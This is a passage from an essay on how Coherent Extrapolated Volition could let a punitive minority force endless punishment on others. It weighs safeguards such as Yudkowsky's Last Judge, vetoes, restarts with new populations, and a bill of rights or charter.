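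If the 1% wanted something only a tenth as bad, failure would be worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 to the others, so they would give up at most 11% of the value of a good future to avoid it. A minority with a crueller wish can therefore extract more. If the torment were a million times as bad as a good future is good, one person in a million would have as much leverage as the 1% in the example. Even a tiny minority could be dangerous if its principle of desert set no upper limit on punishment.

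A procedure could ignore threats that people make only to get their way, but people who want to hurt others aren't making that kind of threat. Since 2023, Arbital has included a note accepting Cederborg's point about the random dictator. Cederborg adds that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, and that successfully building this version would have been "massively worse than extinction." That last claim goes beyond the arithmetic because it assumes that people who want to hurt others would still want to after extrapolation. But only a few of them would have to keep that wish, and extrapolation may not remove it in fanatics.

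The majority might also split. Cederborg imagines a negotiation in which half the heretics are mild, half are severe, and the mild ones are willing to convert as part of a settlement. If converting made them safe, they would have no selfish reason to protect the severe ones.

One fix would be for the AI to do nothing if the talks failed. The minority would then have no chance of becoming dictator and nothing to threaten people with. But if every agreement had to be unanimous, a fanatic could still hold out. Josef might think that an AI able to punish the merchants would be wicked to spare them, and prefer no AI at all. He could then block every agreement that left the merchants unpunished.

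Without unanimity, the majority could overrule Josef, but also the people he wants to punish. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests in its notes that collective decisions would plausibly block the worst outcomes, because fanatics will probably remain a minority. But fanatics could trade their votes for harmful concessions. Requiring a large majority might reduce this risk, though it could let minorities block outcomes that nearly everyone else would find very good.

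*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them. The merchants would then have a say over Lena's wish to imprison them. This addresses the problem directly, without requiring anyone to decide in advance which wishes are cruel. A retributivist would object that it lets a murderer help set his own sentence. But influence need not be a veto, and an idealized Steve might accept ten years in prison while refusing to suffer forever.

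Yudkowsky discussed a similar idea in 2004 with Christian Rovner, who wanted minorities to have power over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure could later give individuals control, but a procedure that began with individual control could never switch to a collective one. He therefore thought it safer to begin with the collective procedure, though he admitted this would be wrong if libertarianism is correct. His argument is weaker for punishment, because a collective procedure could also lead to irreversible punishments.

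### Could anyone stop it?

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is the Last Judge, whom the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge can only approve or stop the whole outcome, so if the AI predicted wonderful lives for 99% of humanity and endless suffering for the rest, he would have to accept both or reject both. A judge who approved of retribution might not object to the suffering.

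A tolerant judge would also have reason to distrust his own horror. Yudkowsky expects any good future to shock us, as America in 2000 would have shocked people from 1800, including many who opposed slavery. He imagines a judge who sees weeping parents, reads wise philosophical justifications for what happened to their children, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Extrapolated retributivists would presumably have excellent justifications too, so the judge would be safer if he asked the people in hell as well as the philosophers.

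A stronger veto would also make mercy easier to block. In the example above, counting opposition three times blocked endless punishment, but the AI would have to count opposition to mercy three times too. If the punitive minority objected to any future in which the guilty went free, its opposition would weigh 3 × 0.768, or about 2.3, against the majority's 0.44. The AI could then neither punish nor show mercy. It might have to leave the question open, as it would if different orders of reflection disagreed. If it had to shut down altogether, it would also leave diseases uncured. The programmers could let people veto harm but not leniency, though a retributivist would say that letting a murderer go free is a harm.

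If the Last Judge says no, the programmers could start again with different people. Yudkowsky suggests an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. But he dislikes giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because it disenfranchises everyone else and requires somebody to define wisdom and kindness. A Nobel Prize in chemistry, for example, isn't evidence of mercy, and a retributivist could just as easily propose a population of stern judges.

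Yudkowsky calls it "gerrymandering" when programmers try many starting populations until they find an outcome they like. He would allow about three attempts, since choosing among three options gives the programmers only 1.6 bits of influence over the future. This is a sensible limit on searching for a favourite outcome but a less persuasive reason to accept a terrible one, and he agrees that further attempts might be better than letting humanity perish.

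The programmers could instead write a bill of rights before they see any outcome. Yudkowsky objects that this would be taking over the world, since the rights would come from the programmers and not from humanity. He adds that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that extrapolated humanity would adopt its own bill of rights, ruling out "deadly darknesses", but he won't put one in the initial procedure.

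His objection is strong against a list of ten rights but weaker against a single ban on extreme, endless suffering, which would leave nearly everything else for humanity to decide. If the ban were a mistake, some people would have suffered less than they deserved, and a later system might still be able to correct that. The ban would still impose the programmers' view on people who sincerely think endless punishment is just, but leaving it out would expose other people to that punishment.

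*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests making such protections mutual. In its notes, it proposes that a charter for a world with superintelligent AI should block acts that people with other moral views, including fanatics, consider extremely bad, unless there are very strong reasons to allow them. For example, the charter would forbid gratuitously burning holy books. Fanatics would then get something in return for giving up hell. But Josef might say that sparing the merchants is extremely bad, so the charter would still have to state which objections count. A ban on endless suffering would also permit a sentence of 800 million years, unless the charter's drafters were willing to set a maximum.
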